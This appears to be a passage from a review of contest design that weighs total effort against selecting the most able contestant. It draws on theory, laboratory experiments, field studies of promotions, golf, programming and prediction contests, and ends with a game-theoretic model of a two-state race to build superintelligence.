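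If the cost of performing is proportional to performance, the size of the shortlist has no effect on total performance. The best single performance is highest with two finalists and one prize, when it is a third higher than without a shortlist. For example, the top entrants in a very large field are nearly equal in ability, so their performances add up, on average, to the value of the prize, which we can set at 1. With two finalists, each performs at a level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely, and the better of the two averages 2/3. Without a shortlist, the total is still 1, but it is divided among many more people, and the best performance averages only 1/2.

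Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, study a version in which finalists learn only that they have qualified. They too recommend two finalists for the best single effort. For total effort, they recommend a shortlist of at most about 32% of a large field, with equal prizes for all but the last finalist. They also report that total effort would then grow in proportion to the number of entrants, even with the prize money fixed, which is hard to accept. A finalist can always do nothing, so on average the cost of her effort won't exceed what she expects to win, and the finalists' combined cost can't exceed the total prize money. Total effort therefore can't keep growing unless ability has no upper limit. *When Everyone Can Submit* notes that earlier models of shortlists often lack a guaranteed equilibrium, which may explain the discrepancy.

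The shortlist in the 2026 model doesn't improve selection, because the most able entrant wins anyway. More able people find it worthwhile to perform better, and luck plays no part. The shortlist does give the designer a better piece of work, but she must be able to rank people by ability in advance, and an employer who could do that would simply appoint the best one. Simulations in the 2026 paper suggest that some error in the ranking does little harm to performance, but a screening that misses the most able entrant one time in ten limits that entrant's chance of winning to at most 90%.

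### One round or two

A designer can split a contest into rounds without knowing anyone's ability. *Incentives and Selection in Promotion Contests* (Stracke, Höchtl and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of choosing which of four workers to promote, when two are strong and two weak. In the one-stage contest, all four compete at once. In the two-stage contest, the employer pairs them at random and the two winners meet in a final. Each encounter is a lottery contest, and the workers know one another's strengths. Applying the paper's formulas to a post worth 1, with a unit of effort costing the strong workers 1, gives these results.

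| Cost of effort to the weak | One stage: effort | One stage: a strong worker wins | Two stages: effort | Two stages: a strong worker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 80% | 0.621 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.561 | 79% |

Stracke and colleagues prove that whenever the workers differ, two stages draw more effort and one stage selects better. When a weak worker has to beat two strong ones at the same time, he is so far behind that he does little, and at a cost of 2 he gives up. In a pairing he has only one opponent, who may also be weak, so he tries harder and the strong have to respond. Pairing therefore makes the weak serious competitors, which both raises effort and worsens selection.

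The first-round pairings create the same conflict. With a cost of 2, pairing strong with strong and weak with weak produces a total effort of 0.583, but a weak worker is certain to reach the final and a strong one wins only 67% of the time. If each strong worker starts against a weak one, total effort falls to 0.550, but a strong worker wins 86% of the time.

Stracke and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Groh and others on the all-pay auction, in which pairing strong workers with weak ones in the first stage was better for both effort and selection. Under a fully decisive rule, the weak are at such a disadvantage that total effort is highest when the two strong workers face each other alone, and these pairings lead to that match. The conflict between effort and selection therefore disappears when the weak contribute so little that the designer would rather exclude them, which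 Stracke and colleagues think is rare in promotions.

### Where the gains come from

Adding a round or changing the pairings only moves the designer along the trade-off between total effort and selecting the strongest contestant, because these changes work through how much they discourage weaker contestants. Barring the favourite is an extreme case of this. A multiplicative handicap between moderately unequal contestants has the same effect when the rule is already decisive.

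The instruments that ease the trade-off use information that the original rule does not. The early leader's bonus uses last year's result, an entry auction uses firms' knowledge of their own costs, and a head start uses the designer's knowledge of how much the favourite values the prize. The early leader's bonus looks the most practical, since most employers have last year's ranking and few know how much a particular employee wants a promotion.

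## Laboratory experiments on effort and selection

The theory so far assumes that contestants calculate correctly and care only about money. Economists test it by giving students money to spend in a contest and paying them according to the results. Experimenters decide which contestants are strong, so they can count how often a strong one wins, which employers can seldom do with their own staff.

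### A knockout with two kinds of first round

Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives vs. Selection in Promotion Tournaments*, measured both effort and selection. Two strong and two weak players compete for a prize of 240 Taler, an experimental currency. They meet in pairs in the first round, and the winners play a final. Each match is a lottery contest in which players buy balls, the computer draws one, and its owner wins. A ball costs a strong player 1 Taler and a weak player 1.5, and everyone knows this.

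As the earlier comparison of first-round pairings showed, pairing strong with strong and weak with weak should draw more effort, while pairing strong with weak should make a strong player more likely to win the contest. Under the first pairing, the final is always between a strong and a weak player. Theory predicts that the strong player buys 58 balls in the final and the weak one 38, so the strong player wins 60% of the time. It also predicts that the four players together buy 56 balls in the first round.

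If each strong player starts against a weak one instead, the uneven matches discourage both sides. Reaching the final is also worth less to a strong player, because he may meet the other strong player there. First-round purchases fall to 40 balls. Players buy an average of 106 balls in the final, up from 96, because about half the time both finalists are strong. Total effort is still lower, at 146 balls compared with 152 when the first round pairs players of equal strength. A strong player wins the prize 74% of the time, because a weak player must now beat a strong one to reach the final.

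Höchtl and colleagues recruited 160 students at the University of Innsbruck. Each student played one version 30 times, keeping the same cost but facing randomly drawn opponents each round. Three sessions of 20 students used each pairing. Two further sessions, one for each pairing, raised the weak players' cost to 2.5 Taler per ball.

| Cost of a ball to the weak | First round | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Strong player wins, predicted | Strong player wins, observed |
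|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Like against like | 152 | 304 | 60% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Strong against weak | 146 | 322 | 74% | 71% |
| 2.5 | Like against like | 133 | 275 | 71% | 62% |
| 2.5 | Strong against weak | 124 | 247 | 92% | 85% |

As predicted, pairing strong players with weak ones instead of with each other raised the strong players' share of wins, by 18 percentage points when the cost gap was small and by 23 when it was large. When the gap was small and players faced opponents of their own type, a strong player won hardly more often than if the winner had been picked at random from the four players.

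The results for effort are less clear. Players bought about twice as many balls as predicted in every version. With the small gap, pairing like with like produced slightly less effort in the first, middle and last ten rounds, whereas the prediction was 4% more. The observed difference was not statistically significant, and an effect as small as the predicted one is easy to miss when behaviour varies this much. With the large gap, pairing like with like produced 11% more effort, compared with a prediction of 7.5%. Both halves of the trade-off therefore appear only with the large gap, and that version was run in only one session for each pairing.

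The evidence on selection is also weaker than it may seem from the 450 plays of each small-gap version. Höchtl and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for the difference, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large about 5% of the time. A common approximation gives that figure when all three session averages on one side exceed all three on the other, but with so few sessions the exact probability of such a separation by chance is 10%. The similar result with the large gap makes the finding more credible, but it is not settled. The same four economists later turned the paper into the theoretical comparison of one round with two by Stracke and colleagues, so the laboratory results rest on the 2011 working paper.

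### Unequal players in lotteries and all-pay auctions

A single match between two players gives a simpler test of whether inequality discourages effort. Fonseca (2009), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, ran lottery contests for a prize of 200 units. In one version the two players were equal. In another, each unit the strong player spent counted 7/3 times as much as a unit from the weak player. Theory predicts that equal players spend 50 each and unequal players 42 each, with the strong one winning 70% of the time.

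Thirty students at Royal Holloway played each version for 30 rounds. In the last ten rounds, equal players spent 85 on average, strong players 62 and weak players 61. Everyone spent too much, but inequality between players reduced total effort by 28%, more than the 16% predicted. The strong player's chance of winning, inferred from average spending and expected payoffs, was about 68%, very close to the prediction.

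Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, ran all-pay auctions in Bonn with 240 participants. The prize was worth 180 to the strong player and 60 to the weak one, and the experiment tested whether bid caps would encourage weak players. A cap makes the contest less decisive, because a strong player cannot outbid a rival who has reached it. The experimenters also varied who wins a tie. Participants played 20 rounds in each role, and the next table covers the last ten of each. The shares of wins were calculated from average bids and earnings.

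| Rule | Total bids, predicted | Total bids, observed | Strong player wins, predicted | Strong player wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 40.0 | 45.7 | 83% | 78% |
| Cap of 29, coin toss for ties | 58.0 | 45.4 | 50% | 65% |
| Cap of 53, coin toss for ties | 40.0 | 52.8 | 83% | 75% |
| Cap of 53, weak player wins five ties in six | 80.3 | 51.9 | 18% | 46% |
| Cap of 53, weak player wins all ties | 68.6 | 58.2 | 13% | 33% |

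In theory, the cap of 29 should lead both players to bid exactly 29, raising total bids by 45% and leaving the winner to a coin toss. In the laboratory, the cap did encourage the weak players, whose average bid rose from 12 to 20, but the strong players cut theirs from 33 to 25. As a result, the stronger player won less often, and total effort did not rise.

Favouring the weak player in ties works like a handicap. When the weak player won every tie, total bids were 27% higher than without a cap, but the strong player won only a third of the time. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that the mild caps did not raise total bids significantly, although their own test of this 27% increase gives a p-value of 0.006. The cap of 53 with a coin toss for ties kept the strong player's share of wins at 75% and produced higher bids than the uncapped auction, but that increase in bids could easily be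 due to chance.

Researchers disagree about how strongly experiments support the discouragement effect. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues write that a large body of laboratory work supports it, while March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, call the evidence mixed. Both cite the same 2015 survey. Fonseca's results support the effect, as do those of Höchtl and colleagues, whose players exerted less total effort under both pairings when the cost gap was larger.

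Davis and Reilly (1998) compared lottery contests and all-pay auctions. According to Fonseca, players spent more than predicted in both, and adding a player who valued the prize more reduced the excess. Overspending may strengthen the case for a less decisive rule when the designer wants effort. If Llorente-Saguer's players had met in a lottery contest, the predicted total spending would have been 45, and the strong player would have had a 75% chance of winning. Fonseca's unequal players spent 47% more than predicted. The same excess here would raise the total to about 66, compared with only 46 in the uncapped all-pay auction. The two experiments differ in their stakes and in how they model ability, so 66 is only a rough estimate.

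### How overspending affects who wins

Overspending does not harm selection in a lottery contest if everyone overspends in the same proportion, because only the ratio of efforts matters. This was roughly the case in Fonseca's experiment, but in the Innsbruck knockout the weak players overspent proportionally more. When the first round paired strong with strong and weak with weak, and the cost gap was small, strong finalists bought 84 balls instead of the predicted 58, while weak finalists bought 72 instead of 38. Those averages give the strong player a 54% chance of winning, which accounts for most of the gap between the predicted 60% and the observed 52%. The four players together spent about 369 Taler on a prize worth 240.

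Part of the excess effort comes from inexperience. In that version, total effort fell from 356 balls in the first ten rounds to 261 in the last ten, while the strong players' share of wins rose from 47% to 56%. Effort at the end was still 72% above the prediction. In the version where strong met weak in the first round, however, the strong players' share of wins fell with experience, from 77% to 69%.

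Players may also enjoy winning for its own sake. The effect on selection depends on whether the stronger player values the prize more or has a lower cost of effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to Anna and 50 to Ben, and winning gives each of them pleasure worth another 20. In a lottery contest, this pleasure raises total effort from 33 to 44 and lowers Anna's chance of winning from 67% to 63%, because the extra 20 is a larger proportional increase for Ben. If the prize is instead worth the same to both and Anna has a lower cost of effort, the pleasure of winning raises both efforts by the same proportion and leaves their chances unchanged. The pleasure of winning therefore cannot by itself explain why the weak players in Innsbruck overspent more than the strong.

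Fonseca considers another motive, a dislike of earning less than one's rival. He estimates that concern about differences in earnings could account for about 80% of the choices in his data, but not for the very high bids.

Contestants exert more effort than predicted in three-person tournaments as well as two-person ones. Chen, Ham and Lim (2011) found this for both favourites and underdogs in *Designing Multiperson Tournaments with Asymmetric Contestants*. With two favourites and one underdog, adding a second prize made the favourites work harder, contrary to theory.

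### Wide variation and dropping out

Spending differs greatly between people, which averages do not show. In the last ten rounds of Fonseca's unequal contest, the weak players spent 20 or less in about a third of cases and more than 100 in nearly a quarter. The strong players' spending also varied a lot. The next table shows how such variation affects his contest when both players spend 60 on average. A player whose spending varies spends 20 half the time and 100 the other half.

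| Who varies | Strong player wins |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Only the weak player | 73% |
| Only the strong player | 62% |
| Both, independently | 66% |

Each extra unit of spending raises a player's chance of winning by less than the one before. If a weak player alternates between high and low spending, his chance of winning therefore falls more when he spends less than it rises when he spends more, which helps the strong player. Variation in the strong player's spending lowers her own chance of winning for the same reason.

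In a knockout, someone who buys twice as many balls as an equally able opponent reaches the final two times in three, so overspenders are overrepresented among finalists. This may be one reason why weak finalists in Innsbruck spent so much. If a weak finalist buys twice the predicted number of balls and a strong opponent buys the predicted number, the weak player wins 57% of the time. A knockout therefore selects for willingness to overspend as well as for low costs. An employer may be glad to promote someone for this eagerness, but a sponsor looking for the most efficient firm would be wrong to select on it.

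The strong player is more likely to win when weak players drop out. Under the cap of 29, weak players bid zero 22% of the time, although theory predicts they never would. If they had matched the strong player's bid the rest of the time, these zero bids alone would have raised the strong player's chance of winning from 50% to 61%. In *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, Riyanto, Yang and Zhu give players cost advantages at different levels of effort. They find that the weakest players, who have the advantage at low bids, instead take part more often than theory predicts.

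Dropping out and overspending can occur in the same contest. In another version of Fonseca's contest, the strong player moved first. She should have spent 86, enough to make the weak player give up, and won every time. Strong players actually spent 64 on average. Many weak players spent little or nothing in reply, but others spent very large amounts, and the strong player's chance of winning was only about 73%.

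Strong players sometimes give up too. When ties favoured the weak player in the Bonn experiment, more of the strong players bid zero. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues suggest that people think only a few steps ahead. A strong player who expects her rival to bid the cap and win the tie sees no point in bidding. Bidding zero was a mistake, because enough weak players also bid zero that even a small bid would have earned more on average. The strong players still won more often than predicted under these rules, because the weak players bid much less than the theoretical prediction.

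### Assigned ability and small stakes

In these experiments, the experimenter assigns each contestant's ability as a number, such as the price of a ball, and tells everyone what it is. Contestants therefore know who is strong and cannot misjudge their own talent. Earlier calculations showed that the conflict between effort and selection can disappear when contestants do not know who is ahead, so these experiments have mostly tested the conditions in which the conflict is most likely to appear.

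The stakes are also small. The prize in Innsbruck was worth 1.20 euros, and the experimenters paid out only four of the 30 rounds. They gave each player 240 Taler to spend in every round. People may spend this money more freely than their own savings or time, which could exaggerate overspending. *Incentives Versus Sorting in Tournaments* adds that laboratory tasks are short and that participants face no distractions, unlike an employee competing over several years.

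Most contest experiments require students to take part, whereas many real contestants choose to enter. *Effort Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments* reports an experiment in which people could choose to be paid by tournament. Average effort was higher than when the experimenters imposed the tournament, and it varied much less from person to person. But people's choices depended mainly on their attitude to risk, so voluntary entry might make effort less variable without attracting the most able contestants.

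The largest gap is that none of these experiments varies decisiveness alone among players of unequal ability. Höchtl and colleagues changed the pairings, and Fonseca changed the players' relative strength and the order of moves, but both used only lottery contests. Weimann and colleagues (2000), whose work Fonseca describes, set r at 8, but their players were equally able, so there was no strongest player to select. The bid caps in Bonn come closest to a change in decisiveness, but they also limit how much anyone can spend.

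A direct test would compare the rule that should draw the most effort with an all-pay auction, using pairs in which the prize is worth a fifth as much to the weak player as to the strong one. Total effort is predicted to be 28% lower in the auction, which should be much easier to detect than the 4% difference predicted for the Innsbruck experiment.

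## Evidence from promotions, sport and innovation contests

Contests outside the laboratory have larger stakes, and many of the contestants have competed for years. Researchers can seldom assign ability or change the rules in these contests, so they look for factors that vary for unrelated reasons, such as the number of vacancies at a firm in a given month or the number of programmers who entered a competition.

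### Promoting the best seller

Sales jobs suit the study of promotions because employers record each person's results in dollars. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses the records of 131 American firms that bought the same sales-management software. The records cover 38,843 sales workers between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Benson and colleagues use "Peter principle" to mean that firms give current performance more weight in promotions than they would if they only wanted the best managers.

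Sales strongly predict promotion. In an average month, 0.23% of the workers become managers. Someone who sells twice as much as an otherwise similar colleague has about a 32% higher chance of promotion. Being the top seller in a team adds a further 0.66 percentage points to that chance, even among workers with the same sales, so rank itself matters, as it does in a tournament.

Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by comparing each salesperson's sales under different managers. Managers who had sold twice as much before their promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6%.

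This comparison could mislead because it covers only people whom the firms promoted. If a firm promotes a weak seller only when she shows exceptional talent for managing, the weak sellers among its managers will look good even under the best possible promotion policy. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at workers who only narrowly won promotion. When a firm makes many promotions elsewhere in the company, it also promotes some workers whom it would have passed over in a month with fewer promotions. The next table shows how these marginal managers affected their subordinates' sales.

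| Manager's own sales before promotion | Subordinates' sales, compared with the firm's average manager |
|---|---|
| Bottom third | 85% higher |
| Middle third | 2% lower |
| Top third | 40% lower |

A firm that cared only about managerial talent would set the same standard for everyone, and the marginal manager from each group would be about equally good. The estimate for the bottom third is imprecise, but differences this large across the three groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the firms evidently set a lower standard for their best sellers.

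Benson and colleagues also estimated the resulting loss. They predicted how well each member of a team would have performed as manager and compared the predictions with those for the person promoted. The best candidate in the team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%, and a teammate picked at random by about 12%. The firms' choices were therefore slightly worse than drawing lots within the team. The prediction uses only a few recorded facts about each worker, such as sales, length of service and how many colleagues shared credit for a sale, so a firm that knows more about its staff might do better still.

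The best sellers in these firms made worse managers than their colleagues did. Luck, which Lazear used to explain disappointing promotions in his 2004 analysis, does not account for this result, because under his explanation the best performers would still be the best candidates.

The firms may have good reasons to accept this loss. If they promoted the best potential managers, their salespeople would have less reason to sell, and those passed over might resent it. Benson and colleagues compared workers with the same sales and the same rank in their team. Those who had outsold the person promoted were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than those who had not. Their sales also dipped for about three months, but the sales of those who stayed had recovered by the sixth month.

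Firms also seem to give sales less weight in promotions when managers supervise more people, since a bad manager then does more damage. Doubling the average team size weakens the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. The link is also weaker in firms that pay a larger share of earnings as commission, because their staff have another reason to sell.

Sharing credit with colleagues may be a better predictor of managerial talent than sales. Workers who shared credit with more colleagues were less likely to be promoted, but those who were promoted tended to make better managers. This result is weaker, since it loses statistical significance when the comparison is limited to marginal promotions. If a firm began to reward shared credit, its salespeople might also start adding one another's names to their sales.

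The study's main gap is that it does not observe how hard the same people would sell under a different promotion rule, so the 30% measures only the loss under the current one. If the firms are acting sensibly, the extra effort and the staff they retain must be worth at least that much. The measure of managerial quality is also noisy. The estimates imply that a manager at the 75th percentile more than doubles her subordinates' sales, but Benson and colleagues acknowledge that estimation error may exaggerate such differences.

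### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Professional golf offers a test of the discouragement effect because Tiger Woods was, for years, much better than the other players. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared other golfers' scores in tournaments Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he skipped. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the tournament. A winning total is usually around 270 or 280 strokes, so the effect is about 0.3%, though one stroke can separate first place from second.

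According to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, Brown found no sign that the others took more risks against Woods and no significant evidence that he intimidated them. The effect disappeared when Woods was playing badly. She concluded that the others tried less hard when he was likely to win. That would fit the theory, but Brown did not observe their effort directly and inferred the drop after looking for other explanations.

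Woods also chose where to play. If he preferred harder courses, scores would be worse in his tournaments even if his presence had no effect, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates his effect from that of course difficulty. Other economists later re-examined the evidence, judged the design flawed and found no superstar effect after adjusting it.

The PGA Tour, which runs the main American professional tournaments, assigns playing partners partly at random. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used this assignment and found that golfers paired with Woods played no worse. This is better evidence against intimidation than against discouragement, because the golfers in the other groups were also competing with Woods for the same prize. Together, these studies leave the effect of a dominant golfer on his rivals' effort in doubt.

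### How well a golf championship picks the best golfer

The PGA Tour's season ends with the FedExCup, a championship played over several tournaments. Connolly and Rendleman (2012), in *Tournament Selection Efficiency*, studied it when it paid 35 million dollars in prizes, including 10 million to the winner. They estimated each golfer's skill and the random variation in his scores, then simulated the competition many times under different rules. They compared the rules using the usual measures of selection efficiency and three new ones, which cover how well the format ranks the whole field and whether the prize money goes to the right people. Reasonable changes to the format made little difference to any of these measures.

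Making a championship depend less on its last event would be a larger change and could matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that one golfer is better than another by one stroke a round, and luck has a standard deviation of three strokes a round for each. The better golfer has the better score in a single four-round tournament 68% of the time, but his combined score over twenty tournaments is better 98% of the time. A championship that depends mainly on its last event therefore ignores much of the evidence about who is better.

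The organisers have a reason to accept this. A score kept over the whole season might leave nothing to play for at the final event, as ABC News' *The FedEx Cup playoffs deliver* explains. In 2024, Scottie Scheffler had won six tournaments and finished outside the top ten only twice, yet the title still came down to one week. He called it silly to describe this as a season-long race.

The FedExCup simulations assume that each golfer plays equally well under every format, so they can't show how the format affects effort. Real golfers might practise less for an event that the favourite was nearly certain to win. The simulations also estimate skill from golf scores, which could underestimate a golfer who tends to do well when the pressure is greatest.

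### How coders respond to more rivals and stronger ones

Online programming contests come closer to an experiment. TopCoder, a company that delivers software through competitions, holds events in which several hundred programmers each try to solve three problems in 75 minutes. It splits them at random into rooms of at most 20, and in events with prize money, the top two in each room win cash. Scores depend on whether the solutions are correct and how quickly the programmers finish them.

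Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 TopCoder contest rooms, with 2,775 programmers, from 2005 to 2007. Each room held 15 to 20 people. TopCoder opened only as many rooms as it needed, so the number of people in each depended on how the total divided among them. Small differences in the number of rivals a programmer faced were therefore close to random.

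Boudreau and colleagues compared contest rooms of 17 programmers with rooms of 19. The weakest programmers scored about the same in both. Programmers of middle skill scored lower in the larger rooms, and the very best scored higher. Only about 5% of observations were in the skill range where more competition raised scores.

The pattern fits a model in which contestants know their own ability but only the distribution of their rivals' abilities. The weakest have almost no chance of winning in either room. Middling programmers are already in a close contest, and an extra rival makes them less likely to win a prize, so further effort is worth less to them. The strongest are well ahead, and working harder to stay there is still worthwhile. Unlike the politicians in the earlier model, who all responded to a larger field in the same way, TopCoder's programmers have public skill ratings, so they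 know much better where they stand.

Boudreau and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the data and estimated that raising the number of programmers in a TopCoder room from 14 to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the top score by 386. The average score in the data was 271. The same programmers would fill fewer rooms, which would cut the prize bill by 44%. Boudreau and colleagues report a 56% cut, but 56% is the share that would remain. If TopCoder spent the savings on larger prizes, the average score would rise by 113 points and the top score by 1,096. A sponsor who needs one excellent program should therefore prefer larger rooms than a sponsor who wants everyone to work hard.

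These estimates extrapolate beyond the room sizes in the data. The study also measures scores, not how often the most skilled programmer won. A larger room widens the gap between the best programmers and average ones, which should help the best to win, but it also adds people who might beat them on a good day. Skill rating, room size and the average rating in the room together explain only a third of the variation in scores, so day-to-day variation in performance probably matters a great deal.

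*Motives, Gender, and Experience* uses TopCoder's two divisions to study the effect of rivals' strength rather than their number. A programmer rated just above the dividing line competes against much stronger people than one rated just below it, although the two are almost equally skilled. The comparison, which covered 1,677 programmers in 38 matches, confirmed that people perform worse against much stronger opponents. Rivals' strength is the cause only if the two divisions are otherwise alike, including in the difficulty of their problems. If they are, this is more direct evidence of discouragement than the golf scores, because programmers near the line can't choose precisely which side they fall on.

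### Leaderboards in prediction contests

Kaggle's contests last weeks or months, so contestants can respond to each other as they go along. Each team submits predictions, such as which customers will buy insurance, and sees its score at once on a public leaderboard. That score uses only part of the test data, and Kaggle determines the winner using another part, which it keeps hidden until the end.

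A public leaderboard might lead teams that are far behind to give up, but it might also make close rivals try harder. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied 57 contests with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. Every contest had a leaderboard, so they fitted a model of when teams stop submitting and used it to calculate what would happen if teams could see only their own scores. They estimated that leaderboards raise the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from teams of the stronger type.

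Showing teams their rivals' scores helped more where a submission cost more relative to the prize, because teams that can't see those scores then tend to stop too early. It also helped more where strong teams' scores varied widely. In such contests the lead changes more often, and a team that has fallen behind has more reason to continue.

In the same records, about 6% of submissions are a team's last. Being one standard deviation further behind the leader adds 2.8 percentage points to that share. When someone raises the top score by a clear margin, teams that finish outside the top ten make about 4% fewer submissions afterwards, while those in the top ten make about 5% more. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a team that keeps submitting is more likely to end up in the top ten.

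The model leaves out any effect of the leaderboard on who enters and assumes that teams don't learn during the contest. Lemus and Marshall therefore also ran an experiment with 44 contests among students at the University of Illinois. They randomly chose half of the contests to have a leaderboard. Those contests drew more submissions and produced higher best scores, with about as many participants as the others. Students in small contests may not behave like professionals competing for $30,000, but the experiment doesn't depend on the model, and both effects are in the same direction as in the model.

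Since the stronger teams account for most of the extra submissions, a leaderboard probably also makes a strong team more likely to win. Identifying the single best team is harder. Public and hidden scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all submissions, yet in about a fifth of the contests the winner was not among the top three on the final public leaderboard. With hundreds of teams, many of the leaders are so close that a small difference in the test data can reorder them. A sponsor who only wants a good prediction loses little, because the runner-up's would have been nearly as good, but the exact order matters more to an employer who uses the ranking to hire the best data scientist.

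*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) argues that sponsors miss an opportunity when they award the whole prize based on the final ranking. It proposes prizes that depend on how the contest has unfolded, which would let a sponsor reward effort during the contest.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

Research funders sometimes make a contest less decisive on purpose, as the British Academy does with its partial lottery. In theory this can draw more effort from equally able applicants, but funders also need to know how it affects the quality of the research they support.

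To estimate the loss roughly, suppose that a funder can support a quarter of all proposals, and that quality and the assessors' errors are both normally distributed. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| Standard deviation of assessors' errors | Fund the top quarter | Draw lots among the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The lottery loses 37% of the gain from selection in both cases. The loss falls from 0.34 to 0.15 standard deviations when assessors are unreliable, because selection then achieves less. The calculation assumes that the lottery doesn't change the proposals. If applicants respond to the lottery by spending less time on polishing, the funder may see weaker applications but the researchers will have more time for research.

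Comparing winners with losers in the draw can show what a grant does for a researcher's career, but not whether the lottery chose worse projects than a ranking would have. Testing that requires comparing funded projects that the assessors rated highly with funded projects that they rated just above the threshold. A strict ranking would have rejected the lower-rated projects, but a lottery funds some of them by design, so their results can be observed. Benson and colleagues could not observe how salespeople who never became managers would have done in the job, and had to rely on months with unusually many promotions.

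To measure the effect on effort, a funder would also have to record how long applicants spend on their proposals before and after the change. The number of applications is a poor substitute, because a lottery may attract new applicants while everyone spends less time on each proposal.

### Ability and decisiveness in the field

Selection is hard to study in these contests because most measures of ability come from results. The golf simulations infer skill from golf scores, and Lemus and Marshall infer a team's type from the scores of its submissions. TopCoder's ratings come from earlier contests, so one lucky day doesn't count as both ability and success. But a programmer who always tries unusually hard, or who works well only under time pressure, will also have a high rating.

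Benson and colleagues come closest to an independent measure because they judge winners by their performance in a different job. They are also the only ones to find that the contest regularly favours the wrong people. The other studies could not have detected such a mismatch. If the best competitive programmers were poor at long projects, for example, their TopCoder scores would not show it.

The effect of decisiveness is even harder to isolate. Brown's comparison changes who competes, the TopCoder studies change the number or strength of rivals, and the leaderboard changes what contestants know. Firms differ in how closely promotion follows sales, but those with a looser link also tend to have larger teams or pay more commission, and either could affect how hard people work. Only Connolly and Rendleman change just the rule, and they do so in a computer simulation where golfers never become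 discouraged or reduce their effort.

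## Models of AI races: who arrives first when the race is less decisive

In an AI race, companies or states use money, skilled labour and computing power to reach some level of capability before their rivals. Decisiveness here means how much an edge in research spending, skill or haste raises a developer's chance of reaching that level first.

In an AI race, effort includes speed that may be dangerous. A developer can arrive sooner by testing its systems less, and outsiders bear part of the risk. A government planning for such a race may therefore want less total effort, like the party that wanted a cheap primary, and may care more about the winner's caution than its skill. Ideally, skill rather than haste would decide the race, but changing how decisive the race is often changes how much both matter.

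### A leader and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that compete to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. If both do the same, the leader wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/s)),

where D is its lead in capability and s is technological uncertainty. The odds depend on D/s, so a larger s means a less decisive race. The paper partly interprets s as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But the two states' chances always add up to 100%, so in the formula s works like luck.

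A state that pauses can still win in this model, so pausing is best understood as going ahead with every precaution. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Its safety level is therefore 0.85, and its gain from racing, which the paper calls the race boost, is (1 − 0.85)/s. If the other state pauses, racing multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e raised to the race boost. The next table shows the results for a lead of 1.

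| Uncertainty s | Leader wins if both pause | Race boost | Added to the laggard's chance if it alone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.75 | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.30 | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 73% | 0.15 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 62% | 0.075 | 1.8 points |

From s = 0.5 to s = 2, lower decisiveness weakens both the leader's hold on first place and the reward for haste. In the first row, the laggard is so far behind that haste hardly helps it. In an ordinary contest, the discouragement effect would make the laggard try less, because it could not recover its effort if it lost. Here the effect does not restrain the laggard, because its haste causes a catastrophe only if it wins. With almost no chance of winning, it risks almost nothing by racing.

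Suppose the lead is 0.2 and, for each state, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −2. At s = 0.1, the laggard would win 12% of the time if both states paused and 38% of the time if it alone raced. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard and pausing 0.12, so it races. The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does, because racing would put a likely victory at risk. The paper calls this situation "Subversion".

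At s = 0.2, the laggard wins 27% of the time if both pause, and racing would raise this only to 44%. Racing is now worth 0.24 to the laggard and pausing 0.27, so it pauses too.

| Uncertainty s | Laggard's choice | Leader wins | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Races | 73% | 4% |
| 0.1 | Races | 62% | 6% |
| 0.2 | Pauses | 73% | 0 |
| 0.4 | Pauses | 62% | 0 |

Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the careful leader more likely to win, because the laggard stops racing. Once both states pause, a further increase only makes the outcome depend more on luck, which lowers the leader's chance. The doubling stops the laggard from racing only if the states think a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 3.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If they think it would be less bad than that, the laggard races at both levels of uncertainty, and if they think it would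 be worse, the laggard pauses at both.

A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's rewards can produce the same restraint without adding luck. Suppose s stays at 0.1 but the loser of a safe race receives 40% of what the winner gets, perhaps because the technology spreads. The laggard then pauses, and the leader wins 88% of the time. A planner who can share the benefits of winning may therefore not need to make the race less decisive.

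In the model, each state has only two choices, and both know the size of the lead. Roussel and colleagues use it to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

### When haste counts for more than skill

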